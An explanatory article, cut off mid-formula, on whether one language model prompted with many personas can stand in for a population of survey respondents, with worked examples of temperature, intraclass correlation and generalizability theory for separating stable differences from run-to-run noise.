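# Can one language model stand in for a population of distinct individuals?

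## What does it mean for one model to answer as many people?

Silicon sampling means giving survey questions to a language model instead of to people. A researcher describes a person in a few lines of text, has the model answer the questionnaire as that person, and repeats this with new descriptions until there are as many answers as in a real survey. The description is called the persona prompt, and the model answering under it is a simulated respondent. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) named the method in *Out of One, Many*, using descriptions built from American election surveys. Companies now sell such answers, and *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) mentions that the market-research association Esomar has issued guidance for buyers.

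A human sample of a thousand contains a thousand different people, most of whom would give much the same answers if interviewed again a week later. A silicon sample of a thousand contains the answers one model gave when the researcher called it a thousand times. Those answers can differ only because the prompts differ or because the model chooses its words partly at random.

### From a prompt to an answer

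A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce an answer, software draws one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023, *Role-Play with Large Language Models*). In an example from Argyle and colleagues, "home" is likely after "Can you come" and "bananas" is not, but changing "come" to "eat" reverses that. A persona prompt is text placed before the question, and it shifts the probabilities of the answers in the same way.

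Inside the network, each candidate token i first gets a score, z_i. The softmax formula, here as Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) write it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Changing it affects how far the most likely answer leads the others, but not which answer leads. Suppose a question has three possible answers with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The leading answer's probability rises to 87 percent at T = 0.5 and falls to 51 percent at T = 2. As T approaches zero, it approaches 100 percent.

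A very low temperature can remove less likely answers from a sample. Argyle and colleagues ran most of their work at a temperature of 0.7 but repeated one exercise at 0.001, where the model gives the more likely answer every time, even when the probabilities are 51 and 49 percent. One task in that exercise was to fill in a respondent's race from their other survey answers. At 0.001 the model filled in "white" for every respondent, while about 80 percent of respondents were white in the human data for the main comparison.

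The draw needs random numbers, and the seed is the number that starts their sequence. A new seed gives a new draw from the same probabilities. It does not change the scores, so it gives the model no new information about whom to answer as. In principle, the same seed, prompt and settings return the same answer. Commercial hosts do not always guarantee this, so *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) uses the stored answers, not the seeds, as its record.

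Users are also losing control of temperature. Suchecki and Florès could not set it for GPT-5-mini, one of the two models they tested, because OpenAI's GPT-5 series does not let users change it. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), a request that sets temperature on Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error, and Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 to leave the setting out.

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) takes the model's probability of each answer option for each persona and averages these into an estimate for a country, without sampling any answers. This removes sampling noise from the estimate but leaves no individual answers to examine.

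Finally, separate calls share no memory. In Suchecki and Florès's design, each call held one persona and one question, with no earlier conversation. Any consistency between a simulated respondent's answers on climate and immigration has to come from the persona text or from tendencies the model shows with every persona.

### Base models, instruction-tuned models and personas

Developers train a language model in two stages. The first produces a base model, which has learned only to continue text, most of it written by people. Given a survey question, it may continue with an answer or with another question. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an instruction-tuned model, which follows requests and replies as an assistant. Ordinary chatbots use this kind of model.

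Pretraining and post-training push a model toward different goals. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) points out that pretraining moves the model's probabilities toward the actual distribution of what people wrote. Given enough training and a representative body of text, both demanding conditions, a base model would continue a prompt in as many ways as people do, and in the same proportions. Post-training aims for a consistent voice and much the same response whenever the same prompt comes in. That consistency is sensible for an assistant but less obviously desirable in a sample of the public.

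Persona prompts vary in form and length. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) counts nine common types. Some tell the model directly who it is, some ask it to think of such a person, and some stage an interview. The demographic facts may appear as a phrase, as labeled fields, or only through a name such as "Ms. Garcia". Suchecki and Florès list 31 attributes for each persona. One is a 47-year-old Polish woman who has paid work, lives in a town, copes on her present income, and finds equal treatment very important and being rich much less so. Kang and colleagues recommend longer prompts that give a whole life story.

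### The first silicon samples

Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter base model that OpenAI released in 2020. In response to the complaint that such models reproduce the biases of the internet, they argued that a model contains many biases, one for each kind of writer, and that the right prompt can select among them. Their prompts were first-person backstories. A typical one begins, "Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative. Politically, I am a strong Republican."

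Silicon sampling corrects for the wrong mix of people in a language model's training text. The overall vote depends on P(V|B), how people with a given backstory B cast their vote V, and on P(B), how common each backstory is. P(B) in internet text differs from P(B) in the electorate, so Argyle and colleagues kept the model's P(V|B) and took the backstories from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running series of representative surveys. This correction doesn't fix the model's errors about how people with a given backstory vote.

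For the elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020 they gave GPT-3 each respondent's race, gender, age, ideology, party identification, political interest and churchgoing, with a few further items where the survey had them. They then recorded how probable each candidate was as the ending of a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". Their results, with the Republican share of the two-party vote:

| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, ANES | Simulated vote matches real vote, everyone | Same, pure independents |
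|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% | 59% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% | 62% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% | 53% |

The shares are close, and the 2020 election came after GPT-3's training text ended. But the matches are less impressive than they look, because the backstory already includes party identification, and anyone told that a voter is a strong Republican can guess the vote. GPT-3 matched the votes of 97 percent of strong partisans but did little better than chance among pure independents, whose party label doesn't help predict their vote.

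Two other comparisons accompanied this one. In the first, 2,873 people judged whether short lists of words describing Democrats or Republicans were written by a human. They thought a human had written 61.7 percent of the survey respondents' lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's. In the second, GPT-3 was given eleven of a respondent's survey answers and supplied the twelfth. The associations between answers were on average nearly as strong as in the human data. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), a similar study from about the same time, replicated well-known experiments with simulated participants who differed only in surname and title.

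Argyle and colleagues got single answers out of GPT-3 in two ways that, oddly, imply different ideas of what a simulated respondent is. In the twelfth-answer comparison, they drew answers at random and chose not to score individual matches because, they argued, two draws from the same distribution need not agree. For the votes, they counted any probability above 0.50 as a Republican vote. Suppose that 60 in 100 people with a certain backstory voted for Trump, and that GPT-3 estimates this share exactly. Drawing at random would give about 60 Trump votes, while the 0.50 cutoff would give 100.

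### A random person or a typical answer?

On the random-draw account, a persona prompt picks out everyone who fits the description, and each call returns the answer of one of them, chosen at random. The idea goes back to a view of what language models learn from text written by many people. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, illustrates this view with an imaginary encyclopedia in which each article has a single author. A third of its authors believe a set of propositions A, a third believe a different set B, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles, without author labels, and then had it generate new ones.

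The network's new articles contradicted one another, but individually 31 percent fitted an A author, 33 percent fitted a B author, and the rest fitted only an author who believes everything. Andreas could identify the type of author with 98 percent accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through an article. When he set that state to the average for A articles, the network produced A propositions 89 percent of the time. So the network as a whole had no consistent set of beliefs, but the text so far could commit it to writing as one type of author. Andreas stresses that this was a toy experiment. Real models do the same thing less cleanly.

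Kang and colleagues apply the idea to today's base models, which they call persona mixture models:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here c is the prompt, u is the text that follows, and z is the speaker, including their beliefs and mood. The formula amounts to choosing a speaker who fits the prompt and then generating what that speaker would say. A few demographic facts fit many speakers, so two runs of the same short persona may produce conflicting traits. Kang and colleagues do not count this as an error, since the description was true of both speakers.

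The prompt also does not pick out one particular person for the model to answer as. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot is asked to think of an object, answers the questions, and at the end names an object that fits its answers. If the last reply is generated again, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits just as well, because no object was fixed at the start.

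On the typical-answer account, the model behaves like a single judge who reads the description and reports what such a person would be expected to say, rather than sampling individual people. Suchecki and Florès, who set out both accounts and favor this one, take their terms from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who distinguished how well a cue predicts something from how much weight a judge gives it. A judge might hear that someone values tradition and rely on that for every question, far more than its predictive value among real people justifies. Suchecki and Florès mean this as a description of the answers and do not claim that the network computes anything of the kind.

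*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) uses one prompt that has the model answer as if it were a person from a given country, and another that has it predict how a person from that country would answer. Only the second is explicitly a request for a forecast, but on the typical-answer account, the model responds to the first with a forecast too.

The two accounts predict different numbers, and Suchecki and Florès's human data provide a reference point. Across 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, the 31 persona attributes explained about 19 percent of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) in answers to 15 attitude questions. The rest reflects differences among people with the same attributes, or noise.

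If the model draws people at random, the persona should explain about 19 percent of the variance in simulated answers, as it does in human answers, and the total spread should match the human spread. Answers from two calls with the same persona should correlate at roughly 0.19, no more than answers from two strangers who share the description. If the model reports the typical answer, the persona should explain nearly all the variance, and repeated calls should give nearly the same answer. Total variance would then shrink to about a fifth of the human figure, or by less if the model overweights the cues in the persona. Suchecki and Florès's two models came much closer to reporting the typical answer, though one of them ran at temperature 0, which would make any model's answers more repeatable.

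Neither account describes a population of people. Real people who share a description differ from one another, and each of them also tends to stick to an answer. Random draws reproduce the differences but not the consistency, while a judge gives consistent answers that don't vary as people's do. The problem grows with the number of questions. If every call makes a new draw, a simulated respondent may get its view on climate from one person and its view on immigration from another, with only the persona text to connect them. A long life story helps on the random-draw account because it leaves fewer people to draw from.

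### Three levels of match

How closely simulated answers need to match real ones depends on what they are for. The weakest test compares item means, the average answer to each question. A stricter test compares distributions, or how many people chose each option, which shows whether extreme and minority answers are represented. The strictest test compares each simulated answer with that of the real person on whom the persona is based.

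Suppose five people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 5, and we have three sets of predictions for their answers. The first set is perfect. The second contains the same five numbers, but each person is assigned the next person's answer. In the third, everyone is assigned the average.

| Person | Real answer | Perfect predictions | Same predictions, shuffled | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
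| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| **Mean** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Variance** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Correlation with real answers** | | 1 | 0 | none (no spread) |
| **Average squared error** | | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Shuffling the answers among people leaves the mean and distribution unchanged but removes all information about who gave which answer. A pollster can still calculate the share of people who answered 4 or 5, but a researcher can no longer tell what person E thinks.

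In the last row, giving everyone the average fails to match the distribution, yet its squared error is half that of the shuffled predictions. This holds in general, because a random draw from the right distribution has, on average, twice the squared error of guessing the mean. A model that drew people perfectly at random would therefore reproduce the public's distribution of answers but predict individuals less accurately than a method that gave everyone the average. Doing better at one level doesn't guarantee doing better at the next, so a researcher has to decide which level the purpose requires.

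When a survey has several questions, a model can match the distribution of answers to each one without matching how those answers go together. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) treats this joint structure as a separate test from fidelity to individuals. Swapping whole questionnaires between people preserves the joint structure even though it gives each person someone else's answers, whereas shuffling the answers to each question separately does not preserve it.

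Testing whether a model can answer as a particular person also requires personas linked to real people. Without that link, personas can yield predictions only about the population, according to *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026). *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) built personas from 30 real respondents and drew 20 answers per persona from each of 31 models. One item, "I don't like changes", was rated on a scale from 1 to 5. For a respondent who had answered 4, one model gave nineteen 2s and one 1. Such errors can be cancelled by errors in the other direction, so a model can be wrong about many individuals and still get the item mean right.

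## How can stable differences between individuals be told apart from noise?

The model that gave nineteen 2s and one 1 for a person who had answered 4 was wrong but consistent. The researchers could see this consistency only because they drew twenty answers per persona. With a single answer per persona, they could not have told a stable 2 from one drawn by chance.

Psychologists have long faced this problem with people. Someone who rates their trust in others at 6 out of 10 on Monday may rate it at 7 on Friday, so a one-point difference between two people could be real or just noise. The methods psychologists developed for such data apply to language models with few changes. Repeating a question is also easier with a model, because a new call is cheap and isn't influenced by the previous answer, which a person might remember.

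### True scores and errors

Classical test theory treats every observed score X as a sum:

X = T + E

T is the true score, the average that a person's answers would approach if one could repeat the measurement endlessly under the same conditions. E is the error, the difference between one answer and that average. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, note that this error can be a real fluctuation in the body at the moment of measurement, not only a mistake. The word "true" is also slightly misleading, because a simulated respondent that answers 2 on nearly every call has a true score close to 2, whatever the real person thinks.

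The theory assumes that errors average out to zero and are uncorrelated with the true scores. The variance of the observed scores is then the sum of the true-score variance and the error variance, Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E). Reliability is the true scores' share of that total, Var(T) / Var(X). If reliability is 0.8, four fifths of the variance in observed scores comes from stable differences between people.

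### The intraclass correlation, step by step

For simulated respondents, the same idea takes the form of a one-way model. Persona i answers a question on call j:

Y_ij = μ + u_i + e_ij

Here μ is the average over all personas, u_i is the stable amount by which persona i differs from it, and e_ij is the run-to-run error of that call. The variance of u is the between-individual variance, σ_u², and the variance of e is the run-to-run variance, σ_e². The intraclass correlation (ICC) is

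ICC = σ_u² / (σ_u² + σ_e²)

The intraclass correlation is the correlation between two answers from the same persona. The answers share u_i but have separate errors, so their covariance is σ_u², and dividing that by the total variance gives the correlation.

Nobody observes u or e directly. To estimate their variances, take n personas with k calls each. The average answer of persona i contains μ, u_i and the average of k errors, so these averages have a variance of σ_u² + σ_e²/k. The mean square between personas (MSB) is k times the variance of the averages, which makes its expected value kσ_u² + σ_e². The mean square within personas (MSW) measures how far answers fall from their own persona's average, and its expected value is σ_e². Subtracting one from the other isolates the persona effect:

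σ_u² ≈ (MSB − MSW) / k

ICC ≈ (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) × MSW)

Suppose four personas answer one question twice on a scale from 1 to 5. The average of all eight answers is 3.125.

| Persona | Call 1 | Call 2 | Average | Squared distance of average from 3.125 | Squared distances of answers from own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 0.77 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.39 | 0.5 |
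| C | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 1.89 | 0.5 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.64 | 0.5 |
| **Sum** | | | | 5.69 | 1.5 |

The four averages have three degrees of freedom, so MSB is 2 × 5.69 / 3 = 3.79. Each pair of answers contributes one degree of freedom within personas, for a total of four, so MSW is 1.5 / 4 = 0.375. The between-individual variance is (3.79 − 0.375) / 2 = 1.71, the run-to-run variance is 0.375, and the ICC is 1.71 / 2.08 = 0.82.

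The four averages have a variance of 1.90, but 0.19 of that is noise that remains after averaging only two calls per persona. Without subtracting this noise, we would overstate the variance between personas, and a noisier model would make the error much larger.

Four personas would be far too few in practice. In *Bias-corrected estimator for intraclass correlation coefficient*, Atenafu, Hamid and colleagues (2012) simulated data with a true ICC of 0.5. With ten subjects, the usual estimate averaged 0.47, or 0.44 if the true scores were skewed. With fifty subjects, the average was within 0.02 of the true value in both cases. In small samples, the estimate can be negative when answers happen to vary more within personas than between them.

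The formula also assumes that the columns are interchangeable, which is true of fresh calls with the same prompt and model. It would not be true if call 2 used a different wording that raised every answer by a point. Liljequist and colleagues call the one-way ICC invalid and misleading in such cases. They recommend two other versions, one that ignores shifts affecting everybody and one that counts them as error.

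### Why one answer per persona is not enough

Suppose the researcher in the example had stopped after the first call. The answers 4, 2, 5 and 1 have a variance of 3.33. The second call alone would have given 4, 3, 4 and 2, with a variance of 0.92. Both figures are estimates of σ_u² + σ_e², though very rough ones with only four personas, and neither shows how much each term contributes. A variance of 3.33 could come from four personas that each give the same answer every time, or from a model that answers at random regardless of the persona.

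With one answer per persona (k = 1), there are n(k − 1) = 0 degrees of freedom within personas, so there is no MSW to subtract. Even ten thousand personas with one answer each would give a very precise estimate of the sum of the variance between personas and the variance within them, but no estimate of either one. The same problem affects the relations between questions. Duan, Yu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sparse Positive-Definite Estimation for Covariance Matrices with Repeated Measurements* that with one observation per subject, a researcher can estimate only the sum of the between-subject and within-subject covariance.

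Some studies of simulated respondents collect only one answer to each question. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) used one completion per respondent and question at a temperature of 0.3, and states that it did not estimate the variation across runs, seeds or paraphrases. A low temperature reduces the noise but leaves the remainder unmeasured. A temperature of 0 may remove the noise from the data entirely, but Messing (2026) observes in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that this only hides the model's uncertainty.

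Human surveys have the same gap. The European Social Survey data that Suchecki and Florès used contain only one answer per person to each question, so they had to assume values for human reliability, from 1.0 down to 0.5. The assumed value affects the comparison. Persona attributes explained 19 percent of the observed variance in the human answers, but they explain 27 percent of the stable variance if reliability is 0.7.

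### Persons, items and occasions

A person's answer to a question can be unrepresentative of them because they were in a bad mood that day, or because the question touched on something peculiar to them. Classical test theory combines these sources of error into a single error term, E. It also offers several reliability coefficients that define error differently. A retest coefficient is sensitive to changes from one occasion to the next, while an internal-consistency coefficient is sensitive to differences among questions. As Shavelson (1991) describes in *Generalizability of Military Performance Measurements*, this leaves a researcher with several reliabilities and no way to say which is right.

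Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, estimates all of these sources together. If every person p answers every item i on every occasion o, each answer breaks down as

Y_pio = μ + p + i + o + pi + po + io + pio,e

and each term after μ has its own variance. The item term is the item mean's distance from the overall average: people agree with some statements more than others. The person term is a general tendency to answer high or low. The occasion term covers shifts that affect everyone, as when the whole sample is gloomier in the second week. Among the combinations, po is one person's good or bad day, and io is a change in one question for everybody, perhaps after a news event. The last term contains the three-way combination together with all remaining error.

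The person-by-item term, pi, matters most for simulating individuals. Suppose a question has an average answer of 3.0 and a woman tends to answer half a point above average, so her expected answer is 3.5. If she answers 5 every time, the extra 1.5 points are the person-by-item signal, a stable fact about her and this question. Without this term, people would differ only in how high they answer overall, so one person could not be worried about the climate but relaxed about immigration while their neighbor was the reverse. If she answered only once, her extra 1.5 points could not be told apart from error.

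*Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) works through a hypothetical writing test in which people write essays on several topics and several raters grade them. The variance components are 0.25 for persons, 0.15 for person-by-topic, 0.04 for person-by-rater and 0.12 for the residual. With one topic and one rater, the last three count in full as error when ranking people, so the generalizability coefficient is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.31) = 0.45. Averaging over three topics and two raters divides the person-by-topic component by 3, the person-by-rater component by 2 and the residual by 6. The error falls to 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.09, and the coefficient rises to 0.74.

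That calculation is a decision study, which uses the estimated components to predict how well another design would work. It can also apply a stricter standard for cases where the grade itself matters, not just the ranking. A hard topic or a harsh rater then counts as error too, and the coefficient drops to 0.68. The ICC is the special case with only one source of error. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, explains that an ICC alone doesn't show whether a study needs more repeated calls, more models or both.

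### A crossed design for simulated respondents

The components translate to a model study as follows.

| Component | What it means for simulated respondents |
|---|---|
| Persona | A persona's stable tendency to answer high or low across questions |
| Question | The average answer to a question, whoever is answering |
| Persona-by-question | A persona's stable view on one question, beyond the two components above |
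| Wording | A shift in all answers when the same prompt is rephrased |
| Persona-by-wording | A shift for some personas but not others when the prompt is rephrased |
| Model | One model answers higher than another across the board |
| Persona-by-model | Two models disagree about how a persona differs from the rest |
| Repeated call | The spread of answers when nothing has changed |

Repeated calls to a model differ slightly from occasions in a human study. Survey participants all experience the same second week, but the second call for persona A has nothing in common with the second call for persona B. There is therefore no "call 2" effect to estimate, only variation among the calls within each cell (each combination of the other factors). A real occasion effect could still arise if the company hosting the model changed it between two rounds of data collection.

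To estimate all of these components, a researcher needs answers for every combination of persona, question, wording and model. For example, 200 personas could answer 15 questions in five wordings with two models, with three fresh calls per combination, for a total of 90,000 calls. Averaging over everything except personas gives the persona effect. Averaging over everything except personas and questions, then subtracting the parts already known, gives the persona-by-question effect. The same method gives the interactions among more factors.

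The repeated calls in each cell are essential. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) fully crosses persons, models, prompt templates, formats and views, and estimates 31 effects. But it has only one observation per cell, so it cannot separate the interaction of all five factors from residual error.

Testing several wordings per persona is just as important, because two persona prompts always differ in wording as well as in the person they describe. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) measures how likely one system was to award money for 1,000 complaints, which two models each rewrote in the guises of 36 personas. Persona effects that held up across both rewriting models accounted for 1.6 percent of the variance within complaints. Another 39 percent belonged to particular combinations of complaint, persona and rewriting model. Because each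 model rewrote a complaint only once per persona, this 39 percent could reflect the persona, accidental wording, or both. A study with a single rewriting model could easily have reported it as an effect of the persona.

The wordings must all ask the same thing. Messing makes this a condition for treating them as a random sample, which allows conclusions about untested wordings. Messing treats models and temperatures as fixed because researchers choose them deliberately, so results for two chosen models apply only to those models.

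Varying one thing at a time takes fewer runs. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures the spread over ten seeds with one wording, then over 30 wordings at temperature 0. It also sensibly treats the spread as undefined, not zero, when a model gives fewer than two valid answers, so that a model that always refuses isn't counted as perfectly stable. But varying one thing at a time cannot detect interactions, such as a rewording that affects only some personas.

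The effect of a prompt's wording can depend on the persona. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven models fill in an ADHD questionnaire as people with low, moderate or high symptoms, using three wordings and 50 runs per combination. Wording accounted for only 0.5 percent of the variance, but that figure is misleading because wording shifted the moderate persona's average by six points on a 36-point scale. That persona averaged 15.1 when the prompt described its traits as numerical ratings and 21.1 when it described them in prose. The high-symptom persona moved the other way, from 30.1 to 28.2. These shifts partly cancel in the overall effect of wording. The statistical model had no persona-by-wording term, so the residual included them, and Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues interpret the residual as fluctuation between identical conversations.

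Once the variance components are known, a decision study can show where additional calls would reduce error the most. Messing did this for AI judges rating the safety of chatbot replies. Using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeated calls would cut it by only 5 percent more, at 120 times the original cost. The proportions will differ for personas, so Messing recommends running a small crossed pilot first. Researchers need only enough repeated calls to estimate the noise, and after that the money is usually better spent on something other than more repeats.

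### What a high ICC leaves open

Researchers often regard an ICC above 0.8 or 0.9 as good or excellent, though Liljequist and colleagues say the standard should depend on the use. Simulated respondents can have a high ICC and still fail in several ways.

A researcher can raise the ICC by choosing personas that are far apart. In the ADHD study, persona accounted for 92.3 percent of the variance in questionnaire scores. The low, moderate and high personas averaged 1.2, 18.5 and 29.0, which covers most of the scale, while the variance within a persona averaged about 8.3. Suppose the noise stayed the same but the persona averages were closer together, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Persona would then account for 9 / (9 + 8.3), or 52 percent, of the variance, even though the models were just as stable. Widely spaced personas are fine for testing whether models can hold an assigned persona,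 which is what Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues wanted to know, but their 92 percent doesn't carry over to a sample of ordinary people.

Averaging has a similar effect. If the ICC for single answers is only 0.10, the average of 100 calls per persona has a reliability of 0.92, because the noise variance shrinks by a factor of 100 while the persona effect stays the same. A reported reliability is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to one call or an average. Pooling questions can also inflate the figure. A single ICC computed over all persona-question pairs counts the model's ability to predict which statements get more agreement overall, as well as its ability to tell people apart.

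Reliability also depends on what stayed the same between repetitions. According to *Beyond classical metrics*, a paper on physiological measurements, reliability always refers to a specified set of conditions over which one wants to generalize. An ICC from repeated calls with one prompt therefore measures reliability only for that prompt. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) reports that personas' answers vary systematically between prompts with the same meaning, so the ICC cannot safely be assumed to hold for other prompts.

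Measured differences in preferences can depend heavily on the prompt format. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, studied this in models rather than personas, asking eight AI models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or losing memory between conversations, in five formats with five repetitions each. Among the five models that gave enough usable answers for the main analysis, 87.6 percent of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's depended on the format, and 12.4 percent held across formats. Repeating any one format more often would not have revealed this dependence. Hung estimates that a reliability of 0.80 would take about 38 formats.

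The ICC also doesn't measure how large the differences between personas are, because it is a ratio. If those differences and the noise both shrank to a tenth of their size, the ICC wouldn't change. Repeatable answers can still be wrong about the person. In Suchecki and Florès's study, GPT-5-mini had a mean ICC of 0.825, but its answers correlated at only 0.26 with those of the real people behind the personas.

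### Three tests

These failures suggest three separate tests for simulated respondents.

*Repeatability* is how consistently the model gives the same answer when it is asked the same question again as the same persona. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) measures this, and it should be computed separately for each question, using fresh calls and preferably several wordings.

*Human-sized variance* divides the stable variance between personas by the variance between the real people they describe. It uses stable variance because run-to-run noise in the total could hide missing differences between personas. Most human data contain only one answer per person, so the human variance includes some error and the target ratio is below 1. If human reliability is 0.7, personas that perfectly reproduced everyone's true score would have a ratio of 0.7.

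*Agreement with real individuals* is the correlation between simulated and real answers across people, again one question at a time. Noise limits this correlation. In classical test theory, its highest expected value is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.82 for the simulated answers and 0.7 for the human ones, even perfectly correlated true scores would give a correlation of only about 0.76.

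Passing one test doesn't imply passing another. Suppose four people answer 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and four personas stand in for them in the same order.

| Simulated answers | ICC | Stable variance relative to human variance | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80 on every call | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50, 51, 52, 53 on every call | 1 | 0.0025 | 1 |
| 40, 80, 20, 60 on every call | 1 | 1 | 0 |
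| One of the four human answers, drawn at random on every call | 0 | 0 | 0, apart from chance |

In the second row, the simulated people are in the right order but nearly identical. The third row shows realistic differences, but they are assigned to the wrong people. In the last row, a histogram of the answers would look entirely human, although the personas have no stable differences at all. None of these tests detects a level shift, because adding 15 points to every simulated answer would leave the whole table unchanged. Detecting one requires comparing the averages directly.

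### Variation within a person and between people

The last row of the table raises the question of whether repeated runs of one persona prompt could count as different people, since they can give many different answers. Molenaar (2004) made a relevant argument about psychology in *A manifesto on Psychology as idiographic science*, which is that findings about how people differ from one another do not, in general, carry over to how one person varies over time. "Idiographic" means concerned with the individual case.

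The argument relies on ergodicity, a concept from physics. According to *When Average Isn't Good Enough*, Molenaar appears to have been the first to apply it to this issue. If a process is ergodic, recording a large group at one moment gives the same average, variance and correlations as recording a single member over a long period, so either record can replace the other. This requires that all members follow the same rules and that the rules stay constant over time, but people differ from one another, and they learn and age. *The New Person-Specific Paradigm in Psychology* concludes that analyses of differences between people apply to the individual only in the rare cases where the process meets these conditions.

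Duan and colleagues note that physical activity raises a person's heart rate, even though active people tend to have lower heart rates on average. Suppose one person's heart rate is 80 on a day with 10 minutes of exercise and 85 on a day with 30, while a fitter person's is 60 on a day with 70 minutes and 65 on a day with 90. Each person's heart rate is higher on the day with more exercise, but the person who exercises more has the lower heart rate. Both relations are real, and someone with data on only one could get the sign of the other wrong.

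Variation within individuals can differ mathematically from variation between them, but only data can show by how much. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* reviews an analysis of six samples by Fisher and colleagues, in which the variance was up to four times larger within individuals than between them. People who felt more fear also avoided more, but within individuals the relation varied widely. One subgroup showed no correlation, and a few people seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid of it. *DTVEM-RE* (Bhattacharya, 2026) reanalyzed mood ratings that 40 outpatients with anxiety or depression had given four times a day for about a month. It found that how strongly a mood carried over to the next rating differed from patient to patient.

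*Statistics is not measurement* seems to overstate the case when it holds that differences between people are uninformative about variation within a person. A theorem that removes the guarantee of a match doesn't show that the two never resemble each other, and the fear study found a range of individual patterns, not a general reversal. The safer conclusion is that anyone who uses one kind of variation as a substitute for the other has to check first that they match.

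Repeated calls to a model are only loosely comparable to a life history, because each fresh call starts from the same probabilities, with no learning or aging in between. As the number of calls grows, the distribution of answers converges to the model's own distribution for that prompt. This may resemble the distribution of answers among people who fit the description, if the model draws people at random. More calls cannot establish that, because they add no data from those people.

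Separate calls share only the persona text, which also makes it hard to study how answers to different questions are related. If a researcher uses separate calls to collect 1,000 answers on climate change and 1,000 on immigration from one persona, then pairs them, the correlation will be zero apart from chance, though among real people these attitudes usually go together. Asking both questions in one call connects the answers, because the second then depends on the first. Only human data can show whether that connection has the right strength.

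In the one-way model, all 1,000 runs of a persona have the same u_i and differ only in e_ij. Calling the runs different people relabels run-to-run variance as between-individual variance but doesn't change the answers. If "respondent 7" gets the same question again, its new answer will on average be no closer to its old one than to any other respondent's, so the ICC across these respondents is zero. A run could count as an individual only if something persisted from one of its answers to the next.

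## Do temperature and random seeds produce different individuals?

A researcher who counts each seed as a respondent should expect an intraclass correlation (ICC) of zero, because runs of one persona differ only in run-to-run error. With 100 seeds and two calls each, the estimated ICC has a standard error of about 0.1, so a value of 0.15 or −0.15 would still be consistent with zero.

Reusing a seed can make random differences look like stable differences between respondents. If "respondent 7" gets the same question again with seed 7, software that reproduces outputs from a seed returns the same answer, and the ICC is 1. This repeats the first measurement instead of taking a second one. A small change to the prompt changes the probabilities, and the seed contains no opinion that would keep the answer consistent.

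Tsai and Lai (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Perceiving*, tested whether anything carries over from one simulated respondent to the next. They had GPT-4o-mini play a series of consumers, each in a separate conversation, and rate the authenticity of logos. They then used each consumer's rating to predict the next one's. Over 814 ratings the coefficient was 0.016, with a standard error of 0.050, so one rating did not detectably predict the next. They wanted this independence because their statistical tests assume it. It also means that a researcher can't return to a simulated consumer after its conversation ends without having kept the text.

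### Answers that share a conversation

Within a conversation, things are different. *QSTN* (2025), a software framework for giving questionnaires to language models, offers three ways to present the questions: each in a new context, one after another in the same conversation, or all together for a single reply. In the last two, the model's earlier answers are part of the text from which it produces the next one. *CAPE* (2025) writes this as

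r_t = f(q_t, H_{t−1})

where r_t is the answer to question q_t and H_{t−1} is the list of all earlier questions and answers. A chance answer at the start can therefore influence everything after it.

Suppose a model answers two yes-or-no questions about trusting other people, and each gets a "yes" half the time. In separate calls, the answers are unrelated. In one conversation, suppose the second answer agrees with the first in 90 percent of runs. The correlation between the two questions is then 0.8. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of internal consistency, is

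α = m / (m − 1) × (1 − Σ Var(Y_j) / Var(Σ Y_j))

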